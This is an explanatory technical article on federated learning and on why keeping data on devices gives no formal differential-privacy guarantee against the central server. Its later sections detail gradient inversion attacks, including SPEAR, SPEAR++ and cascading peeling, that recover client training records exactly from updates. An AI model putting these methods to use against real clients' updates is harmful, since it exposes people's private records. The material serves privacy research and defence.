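# Why federated learning alone gives no formal privacy guarantee against the central server

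## How federated learning works and what a formal guarantee is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate devices or organisations, without gathering that data in one place. Each participant, or *client*, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central *server*. The server combines the changes from many clients, sends out the improved model, and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is excellent training data but also among their most private data. Hospitals and banks adopted it because law or confidentiality often stops them from pooling their records.

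Federated learning reduces what the server receives. What the server can work out from what it does receive depends on the details of the algorithm, who controls the server, and what one counts as a guarantee.

### One round of training

A model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters, written $w$. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a given training example, and training means changing $w$ until the average loss is small. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set up the federated version like this. There are $K$ clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and all the clients together hold $n$. If $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on client $k$'s own examples, the quantity to minimise is

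$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w),$$

which is just the average loss over everybody's examples, as if they sat in one pile.

The simpler of the two basic algorithms is FedSGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. In round $t$ the server sends out the current model $w_t$. Each client computes the gradient on its own data, $g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t)$, and sends it back. The server then takes a small step downhill:

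$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. The weighted sum of the clients' gradients equals the gradient of $f$, so a round of FedSGD has the same effect as one step of ordinary training on the pooled data. The formula assumes that every client takes part. Usually the server picks a random fraction of the clients, called the *cohort*, so the sum runs over the cohort and $n$ counts only its examples.

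One step per round is wasteful, because phones compute quickly and upload slowly (McMahan and colleagues assumed 1 megabyte per second or less). Their second algorithm, FedAvg, therefore has each client do more work between uploads. The client starts from $w_t$, splits its examples into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ takes its own small step,

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla\ell(w;b),$$

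where $\ell(w;b)$ is the loss on that batch. It goes through its data $E$ times and ends at a *local model*, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages the local models to get the next global one:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k .$$

A client with $n_k$ examples that makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k/B$ local steps before it sends anything. With 600 examples, 20 passes and batches of 50, that is 240 steps. FedSGD is the special case with one pass and the whole local dataset as a single batch. In the 2016 experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent.

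Averaging models parameter by parameter sometimes fails. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When both networks had started from the same parameters, the average performed better than either network. FedAvg relies on this, which is why every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$.

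It also means that the server always knows which model each client started from. If a client uploads its local model instead of the difference from the starting model, the server can compute that difference itself: $\Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$. If the client took a single step, the server can divide $\Delta_k$ by $-\eta$ to get the exact gradient. If the client took 240 steps, the server has the first and last models but must guess the ones in between, which makes it harder to work backwards to the data. In all these cases, what the client sends is called an *update*.

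### Phones and hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, divides federations into two main types. In *cross-device* federations, the clients are phones or similar gadgets, possibly billions of them. In *cross-silo* federations, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100.

The best-known cross-device example is Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. Google has used federated learning there to build models that predict the next word, correct typing errors and suggest sentence completions, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). A phone typically joins only while it is idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. Avent and colleagues give the usual orders of magnitude for this classic design: 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 100,000 to 10 million devices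 contributing to one model over 1 to 10 days. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design that Google has since put into production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data to sealed hardware on the server side.

*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) gives a brain-tumour project as an example of the cross-silo type. The disease and the ways laboratories prepare and stain tissue vary so much that no single centre had enough data to train on. Joint training across sites solved this without moving the data to one location. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) calls medical records the classic case because the total number of patients may be large, but their records sit in many separate health systems. Banks have also built federations to detect fraud.

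For anyone asking what the server can learn, the two types differ in ways that matter:

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server know which client is which? | By design, no | Yes |
| How often does one client take part? | Perhaps once per model | Possibly in every round |
| Whose data shapes one update? | Usually one person's | That of all the patients or customers in the institution's training set |

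The cross-device column describes an ideal, and real systems are less strict. In Google's older Gboard system, a phone could contribute again after a set interval, for example 144 hours, so it might contribute several times over a long training run. In a cross-silo federation, repeated participation is normal. After 100 rounds, the server may have 100 updates from the same named hospital, all computed from much the same records.

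### What the design protects

Federated learning does not require a central archive of people's photos, messages or scans, so there is no such archive to steal, sell or use for some new purpose. McMahan and colleagues described the gain as leaving an attacker only the device to target, rather than the device and the cloud. An update also usually contains much less information about a person than the raw examples do. It can never contain more, because a computation cannot add information about its input (the data processing inequality). But the inequality sets only an upper limit, so it does not rule out an update that reveals everything in the raw data.

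The updates are also meant to be short-lived, since the server needs them only to compute the next model and can then discard them. In *Federated Learning*, an April post on Google's research blog, McMahan and Ramage (2017) promised, "All the training data remains on your device". They added that the cloud would store no individual updates, and said the method gave smarter models and lower power use, "all while ensuring privacy".

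That promise makes two kinds of claim. Whether the data stays on the phone depends on the phone's software, and someone with enough patience can inspect that software and watch what it sends. But Google controls the machines that determine whether the server stores updates. Daly and colleagues write that phone owners had no way to verify what ran on the server in the older Gboard system. The 2016 paper by McMahan and colleagues was more careful than the blog post, saying that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral" and that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required."

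### What the server holds at the end

Suppose a federation runs plain FedSGD or FedAvg, with no extra protection, and the server keeps everything that passes through it. When training ends it has:

- every global model it sent out, $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T$;
- the training program it gave to the clients, and so the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local passes;
- every update it received, along with the number of examples behind each one, which it needs for the weighted average;
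- a record of which client took part in which round, and at what time.

For a single client $k$ that took part in the set of rounds $\mathcal{T}_k$, this comes to a file of the form

$$V_k=\{(t,\;w_t,\;\Delta_k^t,\;n_k):t\in\mathcal{T}_k\}.$$

In cryptography, a party's *view* is everything it sees during a protocol, and $V_k$ is the part of the server's view that concerns client $k$. The server may also have information from other sources, such as public datasets that resemble the client's or the account a phone belongs to.

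A federated learning system can reduce the information the server holds. Averaging does not require the server to know who sent which update, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. An operator can also add updates together in memory without writing them to disk. But the server still receives the updates, and nothing in the plain algorithm prevents the operator from reading or copying them.

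### Who might be looking

"The server" means whoever controls the machine. Avent and colleagues define the adversary at the server as someone with root access (full administrator control), either by design or by breaking in. They distinguish two levels of power that this adversary can have.

An *honest-but-curious* server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), Google's review of the method's first decade, says this models an attacker who cannot write and deploy new code on the server but can store all the data that arrives and analyse it at leisure. A *malicious* server may break the protocol. It can choose model parameters that make the returning updates more revealing, send different models to different clients, or fill a cohort with fake clients so that only one is real.

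Someone can end up in one of these positions even if the operator has no bad intentions. An intruder who copies the server's storage has the honest-but-curious view of whatever the operator kept, and an intruder who can change the running code has the malicious one. An employee with the right permissions can get either view without breaking in. A court or government agency gets the first view if it orders a company to hand over its logs, and the second if it can order the company to alter the software. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) treat such cases alike in *SoK*, a survey of techniques for minimising data in machine learning. They reason that the privacy risk depends on which data the adversary reaches and hardly at all on who the adversary is. For the same reason, the question is not whether Google or a hospital consortium is trustworthy.

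Deleting updates protects them from anyone who seeks them later, whether through a break-in or a subpoena, but not from someone who reads them as they arrive.

Such an observer might attempt several standard kinds of attack. *Reconstruction* means recovering the training examples, exactly or approximately; reconstruction from an update is usually called *gradient inversion*. *Membership inference* means deciding whether a particular record or person was in the training data, which can be damaging by itself if, for example, everyone in the dataset has the same illness. *Property inference* means learning a fact about a client's data as a whole that the model was not meant to predict, such as the share of a hospital's patients who come from one town.

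### Two kinds of formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a mathematical statement that, under certain assumptions, covers every attack by a given kind of observer, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testing can't establish this. If every known reconstruction attack fails against a system, that is useful evidence, but someone may publish a better attack later. Two kinds of formal guarantee matter here.

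*Differential privacy* limits how much an output can reveal about any one person. The idea is to compare two worlds, one in which the person's data went into the computation and one in which it did not, and to require that the output look nearly the same in both. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a randomised algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ only in one person's data. Then $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

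$$P(\mathcal{A}(D)\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal{A}(D')\in S)+\delta .$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stronger guarantee. Suppose $\delta=0$ and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person was in the data. After seeing the output, the observer's confidence that the person was included can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is about 52.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 73% at $\varepsilon=1$, and 99.995% at $\varepsilon=10$, which is hardly a limit. The bound holds regardless of the observer's other knowledge or computing power.

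Delta is an allowance for failure, and it must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. With a million people, an algorithm that picked one at random and published that person's entire record would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$.

The inequality compares probabilities, so a useful algorithm can satisfy it only by adding randomness, scaled to the influence one person can have on its output. Plain FedSGD and FedAvg add no randomness for this purpose.

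The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one person's data". Avent and colleagues explain that in federated learning the two datasets differ by all the records of a single client, so on a phone the guarantee covers everything its owner typed. This is stronger than the older convention, in which the datasets differ by one record. The choice is harder in a cross-silo federation. If the unit is the whole client, the guarantee has to hide an entire hospital, which is hard to do when there are only ten. If the unit is a single record, the guarantee protects one patient's scan, but it gives less protection to a patient who has twenty scans and does not hide the hospital's overall mix of cases.

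*Secure computation* lets several parties with private inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ compute an agreed function $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, with the guarantee that each party learns the output and nothing else. In effect, the protocol replaces a fully trusted outsider who would collect the inputs, announce the result and forget the rest. The guarantee is usually made exact by requiring a simulator, an efficient program that takes only a party's own input and the output and produces a fake transcript that no efficient test can distinguish from the messages the party really received. The real messages therefore give the party nothing useful that it couldn't have computed from its input and the output. In federated learning, the natural choice of $f$ is the sum of the updates, and a protocol that computes it this way is called *secure aggregation*. The proofs usually assume that nobody can break the underlying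 cryptography and that no more than some fraction of the participants are conspiring. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware that seals running code off from the machine's owner, aim for the same result but replace some of the mathematics with assumptions about the hardware.

Secure computation does not limit what the output itself reveals. If two colleagues use a flawless protocol to compute their average salary, each can still work out exactly what the other earns. Differential privacy limits what an output reveals, but it does not restrict who sees the inputs during the computation.

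### A guarantee belongs to one observer

Both definitions are about what some particular party sees, and in a federation different parties see very different things. Adapting a list of threats from Avent and colleagues:

| Observer | What it sees in plain federated learning |
|---|---|
| The server | Every model, every update, the attendance record |
| Another client | The models from the rounds it joins |
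| Engineers and analysts | Whatever models the operator gives them, perhaps from several training runs |
| The public | The final model, or only its predictions |

In the most common way of adding differential privacy, the server collects the updates, sums them, adds random noise to the total and releases only the noisy models. The inequality above then applies to anyone who downloads the final model, but not to the server, which received every update before the noise was added. More than thirty Gboard language models were released with a guarantee of this kind, and Daly and colleagues note in the 2024 retrospective that it holds "when assuming the server will honestly add noise". Staab and colleagues point out more generally that a defence against someone who sees only the trained model assumes that every party earlier in the chain is trusted.

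The obvious repair is for each client to add noise before it sends anything, an approach called *local* differential privacy. The server's own view then satisfies the inequality. But each client must add enough noise to hide its data on its own, and the noise from all the clients adds up in the total. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar et al., 2023) notes that local methods require little trust, but the usefulness of their results is provably limited. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) similarly describes a basic federated system as having to choose between adding excessive noise on each device and assuming that the provider is honest.

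A single system can therefore have several epsilons. Avent and colleagues sketch one in which the guarantee against the server's administrator has a bound of $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee against the analysts who receive the results has a stronger one, $\varepsilon'<\varepsilon$. If the administrator controls more clients than the designers allowed for, the guarantee against the administrator may weaken to a larger $\varepsilon_0$. An epsilon can't be interpreted without knowing which observer it applies to, and an epsilon for the final model doesn't limit what the server learned during training.

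## Why keeping data on the device is not a guarantee

A federation with one client, one reading and one parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose a phone app estimates a person's resting heart rate, and its whole model is a single number $w$, the predicted beats per minute. The loss on a reading $x$ is half the squared error,

$$\ell(w;x)=\tfrac12\,(w-x)^2,$$

so the gradient is $w-x$. The server sends out $w=70$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The client holds one reading, 93. Its gradient is $70-93=-23$, and one training step moves the parameter by $-0.1\times(-23)=+2.3$. The client sends +2.3 and keeps the reading on the phone.

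The server already knows the 70 and the 0.1, because it chose both. So it can compute

$$70+\frac{2.3}{0.1}=93 .$$

The app's promise that the data stays on the device is true, and the server has the reading anyway.

Extra local training, as in FedAvg, doesn't protect the reading here. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between $w$ and the reading, so after $m$ steps the update is $(1-0.9^m)(93-70)$. After five steps, it is about +9.42. The server set the number of steps, so it can divide by $1-0.9^5 = 0.40951$ and get 23 again.

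### Why this breaks differential privacy

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's data. Let $D$ hold the reading 93 and $D'$ the reading 60. With 60, the client would have sent $-0.1\times(70-60)=-1.0$. Now let $S$ be the set containing the single output +2.3. Nothing in this training step is random, so that output has probability 1 under $D$ and probability 0 under $D'$, and the inequality becomes

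$$1\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta .$$

No choice of $\varepsilon$ helps, because $e^\varepsilon$ multiplies a probability of zero. The definition of differential privacy therefore holds only with $\delta=1$, a condition every algorithm meets, including one that publishes the data.

The same argument works for any model. If a client computes its update by a fixed rule, and changing one person's data changes the update, then the original update has probability 1 with the original data and 0 with the changed data. This rules out a formal privacy guarantee. A fixed rule avoids the problem only if nobody's data ever affects the update, and then the model learns nothing. Other clients' updates and later rounds don't help, because the server still sees this update, and extra information can't make the two datasets harder to tell apart.

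Failing the definition doesn't always mean leaking everything. If the client sent only the sign of its change, the server would learn that the reading was above 70 and little else. The inequality would still require $\delta=1$, because 93 always produces a plus and 60 always a minus. The client would leak much less, but without the kind of proven limit that differential privacy provides.

### Several readings, and one more parameter

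Most phones would hold more than one reading. Suppose the client has readings of 93, 60 and 72 and takes one step using all three. The gradient is 70 minus their mean, the update is +0.5, and the server can recover the mean, 75. Many sets of three readings average 75, so averaging does protect the individual readings. But this protection is accidental, comes with no guarantee, and is easily broken.

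The server can sometimes recover a single reading from a mean. Suppose it receives a mean of 75 and a count of three readings. If it already knows that two of them are 60 and 72, the third is $3\times75-60-72=93$. It can also recover a reading by comparing rounds. If the person adds one reading before the next round and the mean moves to 77, the new reading is $4\times77-3\times75=83$.

A small change to the model also lets the server recover both readings. Suppose the model has a second parameter $v$, a correction for the evening, so that it predicts $w$ in the morning and $w+v$ in the evening. It starts from $w=70$ and $v=0$, and the client has readings of 93 in the morning and 81 in the evening. The gradient for $v$ depends only on the evening reading and is half of $70-81$, or $-5.5$. The gradient for $w$ depends on both and is half of $(70-93)+(70-81)$, or $-17$. The client sends +0.55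 for $v$ and +1.7 for $w$. The server scales these back up and finds that the evening reading was 11 above 70 and that the two readings exceeded 70 by a total of 34. The morning reading was therefore 23 above 70, so the readings were 93 and 81.

The protocol, the phone and the privacy policy were the same in both versions, but an engineer added a parameter to improve predictions. Neural networks have thousands of parameters or many more, and each gives the server another equation. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks on federated learning, notes that sending updates protects privacy only if nobody can reverse-engineer them, and that this condition has failed in a wide variety of settings. Staab and colleagues point out that these failures include the recovery of full training examples from one user's update.

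### Why the randomness already in training is not enough

Clients often train on randomly drawn batches, and some networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Perhaps this supplies the randomness that differential privacy requires, with no need to add more.

Batch sampling gives only weak protection. If the phone holds ten different readings, one of them 93, and draws one at random each round, it sends +2.3 with probability 1/10. If the 93 is replaced with a value that appears nowhere else on the phone, that probability falls to 0, so $\delta$ must be at least 1/10. This is much like an algorithm that picks a person at random and publishes their record. Over 20 rounds, the chance of drawing the 93 at least once is about 88%. This calculation covers only a single reading. If the guarantee has to cover everything on the phone, as it usually does in cross-device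 systems, the comparison replaces all ten readings with ten others. No update is possible under both sets of readings, so $\delta$ is again 1.

Dropout would not reliably protect the reading in the one-parameter model either. It would sometimes switch the parameter off, making the update zero, but otherwise the update would reveal the reading as before.

Neither kind of randomness depends on how much one person can affect the update. A client whose ten readings are all 93 sends the same update whichever readings it draws, so the randomness vanishes in the case where it is most needed. One person's effect on the update also has no upper limit. The update is a tenth of the gap between the reading and 70, so a faulty sensor that records 930 produces an update of +86. Noise can hide a person only if it is large compared with the most that person could have changed the update. For that reason,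 differentially private training first *clips* each update, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed size, and then adds noise in proportion to that size. Plain FedSGD and FedAvg neither clip updates nor add noise.

Researchers have tried to use the randomness already present in training to protect privacy. Hyland and Tople (2019) measured it on four datasets in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Random sampling almost always changed the trained parameters more than a change in the data did. But they calculated their values of $\varepsilon$ for particular datasets, while differential privacy has to hold for all datasets, and they still had to add noise to reach a chosen privacy target.

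*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) assumes that clients clip their gradients and that secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. The other clients' random sampling might then hide any one client's update, but only if that randomness is independent of the update and covers every value it could take. In the paper's counterexample, three of four clients send zeros in the last quarter of the parameters and the fourth doesn't. If the fourth client changes one record, the server can see the effect on those parameters because the other clients add no randomness there.

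Zhang and colleagues proved a privacy guarantee for the special case in which the combined randomness follows a bell curve that spreads in every direction. The size of $\varepsilon$ then depends on how narrow the curve is in its narrowest direction. Large neural networks rarely meet this condition because a batch update is a weighted mix of the gradients of individual examples, and when a model has more parameters than there are examples, those gradients can't cover every direction. They concluded that the conditions almost never hold in practice and that clients still need to add noise.

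### What a failed attack shows

One successful reconstruction proves that a system leaks, but a failed one doesn't prove that the system is private, because a different attack might succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, described this imbalance across computer security: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse." *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from CDEI, a British government unit that advised on data and AI, concludes that federated learning alone is not a complete solution because attackers have extracted training data from updates.

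Dropout is a good example of how this goes wrong. In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022) ran a leading gradient inversion attack of the time, which adjusts a dummy image until its gradient matches the client's. They tested it on a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, training on small colour photographs. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, the reconstructions scored 0.87 without dropout and 0.01 with a dropout rate of 25%. Dropout also raised the model's accuracy by six percentage points. These results alone would suggest that dropout defends against the attack without reducing accuracy.

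They then gave the attacker the dropout masks, which record which neurons the client had switched off, and the score rose to 0.93. A real server doesn't have the masks, so they wrote a new attack that searches for the masks and the image together. It reconstructed client data with high fidelity. The update had contained enough information to recover the image, but the first attack couldn't use it.

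Averaging the results of a privacy attack can be misleading, even if the attack is strong. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five defences that had no formal guarantee. They adapted membership inference attacks to each defence, aimed them at the most vulnerable examples, and found about ten times more leakage than the original tests had. They attacked finished models, so their numbers don't carry over to updates, but the lesson about testing does.

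An absurd defence called "name and shame" was invented to show the flaw in the usual way of testing privacy defences. It outputs 1 if one particular record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Across a test set of 50,000 records, an attacker's rate of correct identifications can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence looks nearly perfect even though the person whose record it reports on has no privacy.

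Daly and colleagues reported in 2024 that phones training Android's smart text selection models added noise to their updates before secure aggregation, but too little for a meaningful formal guarantee. Google therefore tested those models' privacy by measuring how much they had memorised. This is reasonable engineering, but the result covers only the memorisation the test could detect.

A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks devised later, because any attack is a computation on the output and no such computation can weaken the bound. Outside knowledge, such as the two readings that revealed the 93, can't weaken it either. Over repeated use, the total $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the values for each round, so 20 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.1$ against the server give at most $\varepsilon=2$.

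Differential privacy limits only how much a person's participation changes what others can learn about them, so others may still learn things about that person. If the trained model shows that distance runners have low resting heart rates, anyone who knows that a certain woman runs marathons can guess that hers is low, and could have done so even if her phone had never taken part.

### The practical case for keeping data local

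Supporters of plain federated learning can still reasonably argue that people are safer when less of their data is stored centrally, even without a formal guarantee. Most operators will never try to invert an update, and a thief who steals a database of raw records doesn't need to invert anything. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues, credits the basic design with "significant practical privacy improvements" over central collection, but says in the same sentence that there is "still no formal guarantee of privacy".

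Some evidence suggests that a method can protect privacy without a useful proof. Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with a standard differentially private training method, using so little noise that its provable guarantee was meaningless. At similar accuracy, it still protected the most vulnerable examples better than all five. Staab and colleagues add that a bound on membership inference doesn't translate directly into a bound on other harms, such as inferring a patient's attributes, and that a method with no guarantee might protect better against those.

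Data minimisation leaves most people less exposed than they would be with a central archive. But it doesn't establish how much any particular person is exposed, which can differ greatly between two people in the same federation. In the heart-rate example, the server receives one number from a phone, with no timestamps, location or history. If the phone holds hundreds of readings, that number reveals only their average, but if it holds a single reading, the number is that reading.

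Daly and colleagues at Google wrote in 2024 that claiming a system is "doing FL" "is not (and has never been) sufficient" to give a full picture of its privacy properties. They listed no formal anonymisation in their summary of practice from 2017 to 2020, and acknowledged that a dishonest or compromised provider could have analysed individual updates to infer private details. The field's 2019 definition of federated learning required raw data to stay with the client. Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that drops this requirement and instead asks that clients control which computations may use their data and how far the results are anonymised.

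Google's newer Gboard system, in which phones upload encrypted training data to sealed hardware, meets the second definition but not the first. Kairouz and colleagues warned against such designs in 2019 because, if the hardware's security fails, an attacker gets the raw examples rather than just updates. But Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that the newer system has a differential privacy guarantee that outsiders can check, which the older system lacked even though it kept the data on the phone.

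## Exact recovery of training records from one update

In the heart-rate example, one extra parameter let the server work out both readings. Many neural networks have the same weakness throughout their first layer, where each neuron has two sets of gradients. An honest-but-curious server can sometimes divide one set by the other and recover a complete training record.

### One neuron and one record

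In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron receives every number in the input. Neuron $j$ multiplies the input $x$ by its own list of weights $w_j$ and adds one more parameter, its bias $b_j$:

$$z_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j .$$

The neuron outputs $z_j$ if $z_j$ is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), and a neuron *fires* on a record when $z_j$ is positive.

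The loss depends on $w_j$ and $b_j$ only through $z_j$. Let $c_j=\partial\ell/\partial z_j$ be the neuron's *sensitivity*, meaning how fast the loss changes as $z_j$ rises. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_j}=c_j\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_j}=c_j .$$

The server can't know $c_j$ in advance, because it depends on the record, its label and the rest of the network. But the client sends $c_j$ as the gradient of the bias, so the server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get $x$.

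Suppose a hospital's record holds a pulse of 93, a temperature of 38 and a breathing rate of 20. A neuron has weights 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 and a bias of −5, so $z=9.3-7.6+6-5=2.7$ and it fires. If the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is −0.4, the hospital sends a weight gradient of (−37.2, −15.2, −8.0) and a bias gradient of −0.4. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers 93, 38 and 20. If the hospital sends the change in its parameters instead, both gradients are multiplied by minus the learning rate, which cancels in the division. Every neuron that fires gives the same answer. A neuron that doesn't fire has zero weight and bias gradients, so the server can't recover the record from it.

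### What a batch changes

Clients usually compute a gradient over a batch of records. Each neuron's gradient is then a sum over $A_j$, the set of records on which it fires:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\sum_{i\in A_j}c_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}=\sum_{i\in A_j}c_{ij}.$$

(The batch average divides both sums by the number of records, which cancels in the ratio, so the examples here ignore it.)

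If we add a second patient with a pulse of 60, a temperature of 36 and a breathing rate of 12, then $z=-2.6$ for this patient and the neuron does not activate. The division still gives 93, 38 and 20. The neuron has *isolated* the first patient, so the second patient's data does not hide the first patient's.

A third patient, with readings of 80, 37 and 18, has $z=1.0$ and makes the neuron fire. If the sensitivity is +0.1, the weight gradient becomes (−29.2, −11.5, −6.2), the bias gradient −0.3, and their ratio about (97.3, 38.3, 20.7). This ratio is a weighted mixture, 4/3 of the first patient's readings minus 1/3 of the third's, and matches no patient. The weights in such a mixture always add up to one, but some can be negative, which is why the mixture has a higher pulse than either patient.

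The server could not separate the records using one neuron alone, but a layer may have a thousand neurons, each giving a different mixture of the same few records.

### Unmixing the batch

Until 2024, attacks from the honest-but-curious position could recover a single record exactly but a batch only approximately. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, recovered whole batches exactly. Their method starts by stacking the weight gradients of all $m$ neurons into one matrix $G$, which factors as

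$$G=C\,X .$$

Here $X$ has one row for each of the $b$ records, and $C$ holds the sensitivity of every neuron to every record. The server has $G$ and tries to recover $X$. When $b$ is smaller than both the layer width and the input dimension, every row of $G$ is a linear combination of the same $b$ records, so the rank of $G$ (the number of independent rows) is normally $b$. The server can therefore infer the batch size even if nobody reports it.

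Splitting $G$ into two matrices $L$ and $R$ of the right shapes is routine, but there are infinitely many ways to do it, since any invertible $b\times b$ matrix $Q$ gives another valid split, $(LQ)(Q^{-1}R)$. Exactly one $Q$ gives the real sensitivities and records, apart from their order.

The server can recover $Q$ because ReLU makes $C$ sparse. A neuron that is inactive on a record has a sensitivity of exactly zero for that record, and in a freshly initialised network about half the entries of $C$ are zero. If the server guesses a column $q$ of $Q$ correctly, about half the entries of $Lq$ are therefore zero, whereas a wrong guess mixes several columns of $C$ and leaves far fewer zeros. To generate guesses, the server picks $b-1$ neurons at random and solves for a nonzero $q$ that makes $Lq$ zero at all of them. If those neurons are all inactive on the same record, the solution is that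 record's column of $Q$ up to scale, and the bias gradients determine the scale.

For a batch of $b$ records, the chance that a random pick works is roughly $b/2^{b-1}$, so each extra record nearly doubles the search. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 picks on average, which a graphics card handles easily. With 200 neurons per layer, the attack perfectly recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 photographs, each 720 pixels square, in under three minutes per batch. On small images, its success rate fell from 99% at a batch of 20 to 63% at 24, because the search more often ran past its limit of two billion picks.

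Local training does not necessarily prevent exact recovery. When a client takes many steps on the same records, each step's gradient is a mixture of those records, and so is the total. Dimitrov and colleagues attacked FedAvg updates made of 80 local steps and still recovered 97 of 100 batches. The attack also worked on trained networks. Its main restriction is that it needs a fully connected layer with ReLU. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, such a layer often comes late, so the attack recovers the features that reach that layer, and the server can only approximate the image from them.

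*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) stopped the search's running time from growing exponentially with batch size, which for 19 months had looked like a natural defence for larger batches. It replaced the random picks with dictionary learning, an established technique for splitting data into a few components. The method starts from a random $q$ of length 1 and adjusts it to minimise the sum of the absolute values of $Lq$. The minima tend to lie at the columns of $Q$.

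With 1,000 neurons in the layer, the new attack recovered every batch of 65 records, 41% of batches of 100 and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150. The largest batch the attack can recover grows a little more slowly than the number of neurons.

Dimitrov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a server can store gradients more or less indefinitely, so clients also need protection from future attacks. For example, a server that stored an update from a batch of 65 records in March 2024 could not have separated the records in it at the time with *SPEAR* alone, but by October 2025 it could have done so if the layer was wide enough.

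### Subtracting what is already known

The three-patient example also shows a simpler way to unmix a batch. Suppose the layer has a second neuron, with weights 0, −4 and 1 and a bias of 131. Its $z$ is −1, −1 and +1 for the three patients, so it fires only on the third, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that patient's record, 80, 37 and 18. The server can run this record through its own copy of the model to calculate what the record added to the first neuron's gradients, which is (8.0, 3.7, 1.8) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Subtracting these from the first neuron's gradients leaves (−37.2, −15.2, −8.0) and −0.4, and dividing again gives another patient's record, 93, 38 and 20.

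*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) turned this idea into an attack. Subtracting a recovered record's contribution can leave other neurons with only one unknown record. The attack recovers those records and subtracts them in turn, until no neuron has exactly one unknown record left. The method comes from erasure codes, which rebuild a file from combined fragments in the same way.

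The server must identify which of its ratios are real records, because subtracting a mixture would corrupt every later step. It also needs each record's label, since the sensitivities depend on it. For each candidate record, the server tries every possible label, computes the bias gradient that the record would have produced with that label, and compares it with the one it received. A real record with its true label matches exactly, while a mixture doesn't match under any label. The server can therefore confirm the real records and their labels without having seen the client's data.

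The table gives the average share of records that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered when the server did not modify the model, which had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
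| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The network in these tests had random initial parameters, although the abstract calls it "honestly trained". The figures therefore show what leaks in the first round of an honest federation, and later rounds might leak more or less. The experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than training normally uses. The extra precision probably helps the attack, because its rounding errors carry over from one subtraction to the next.

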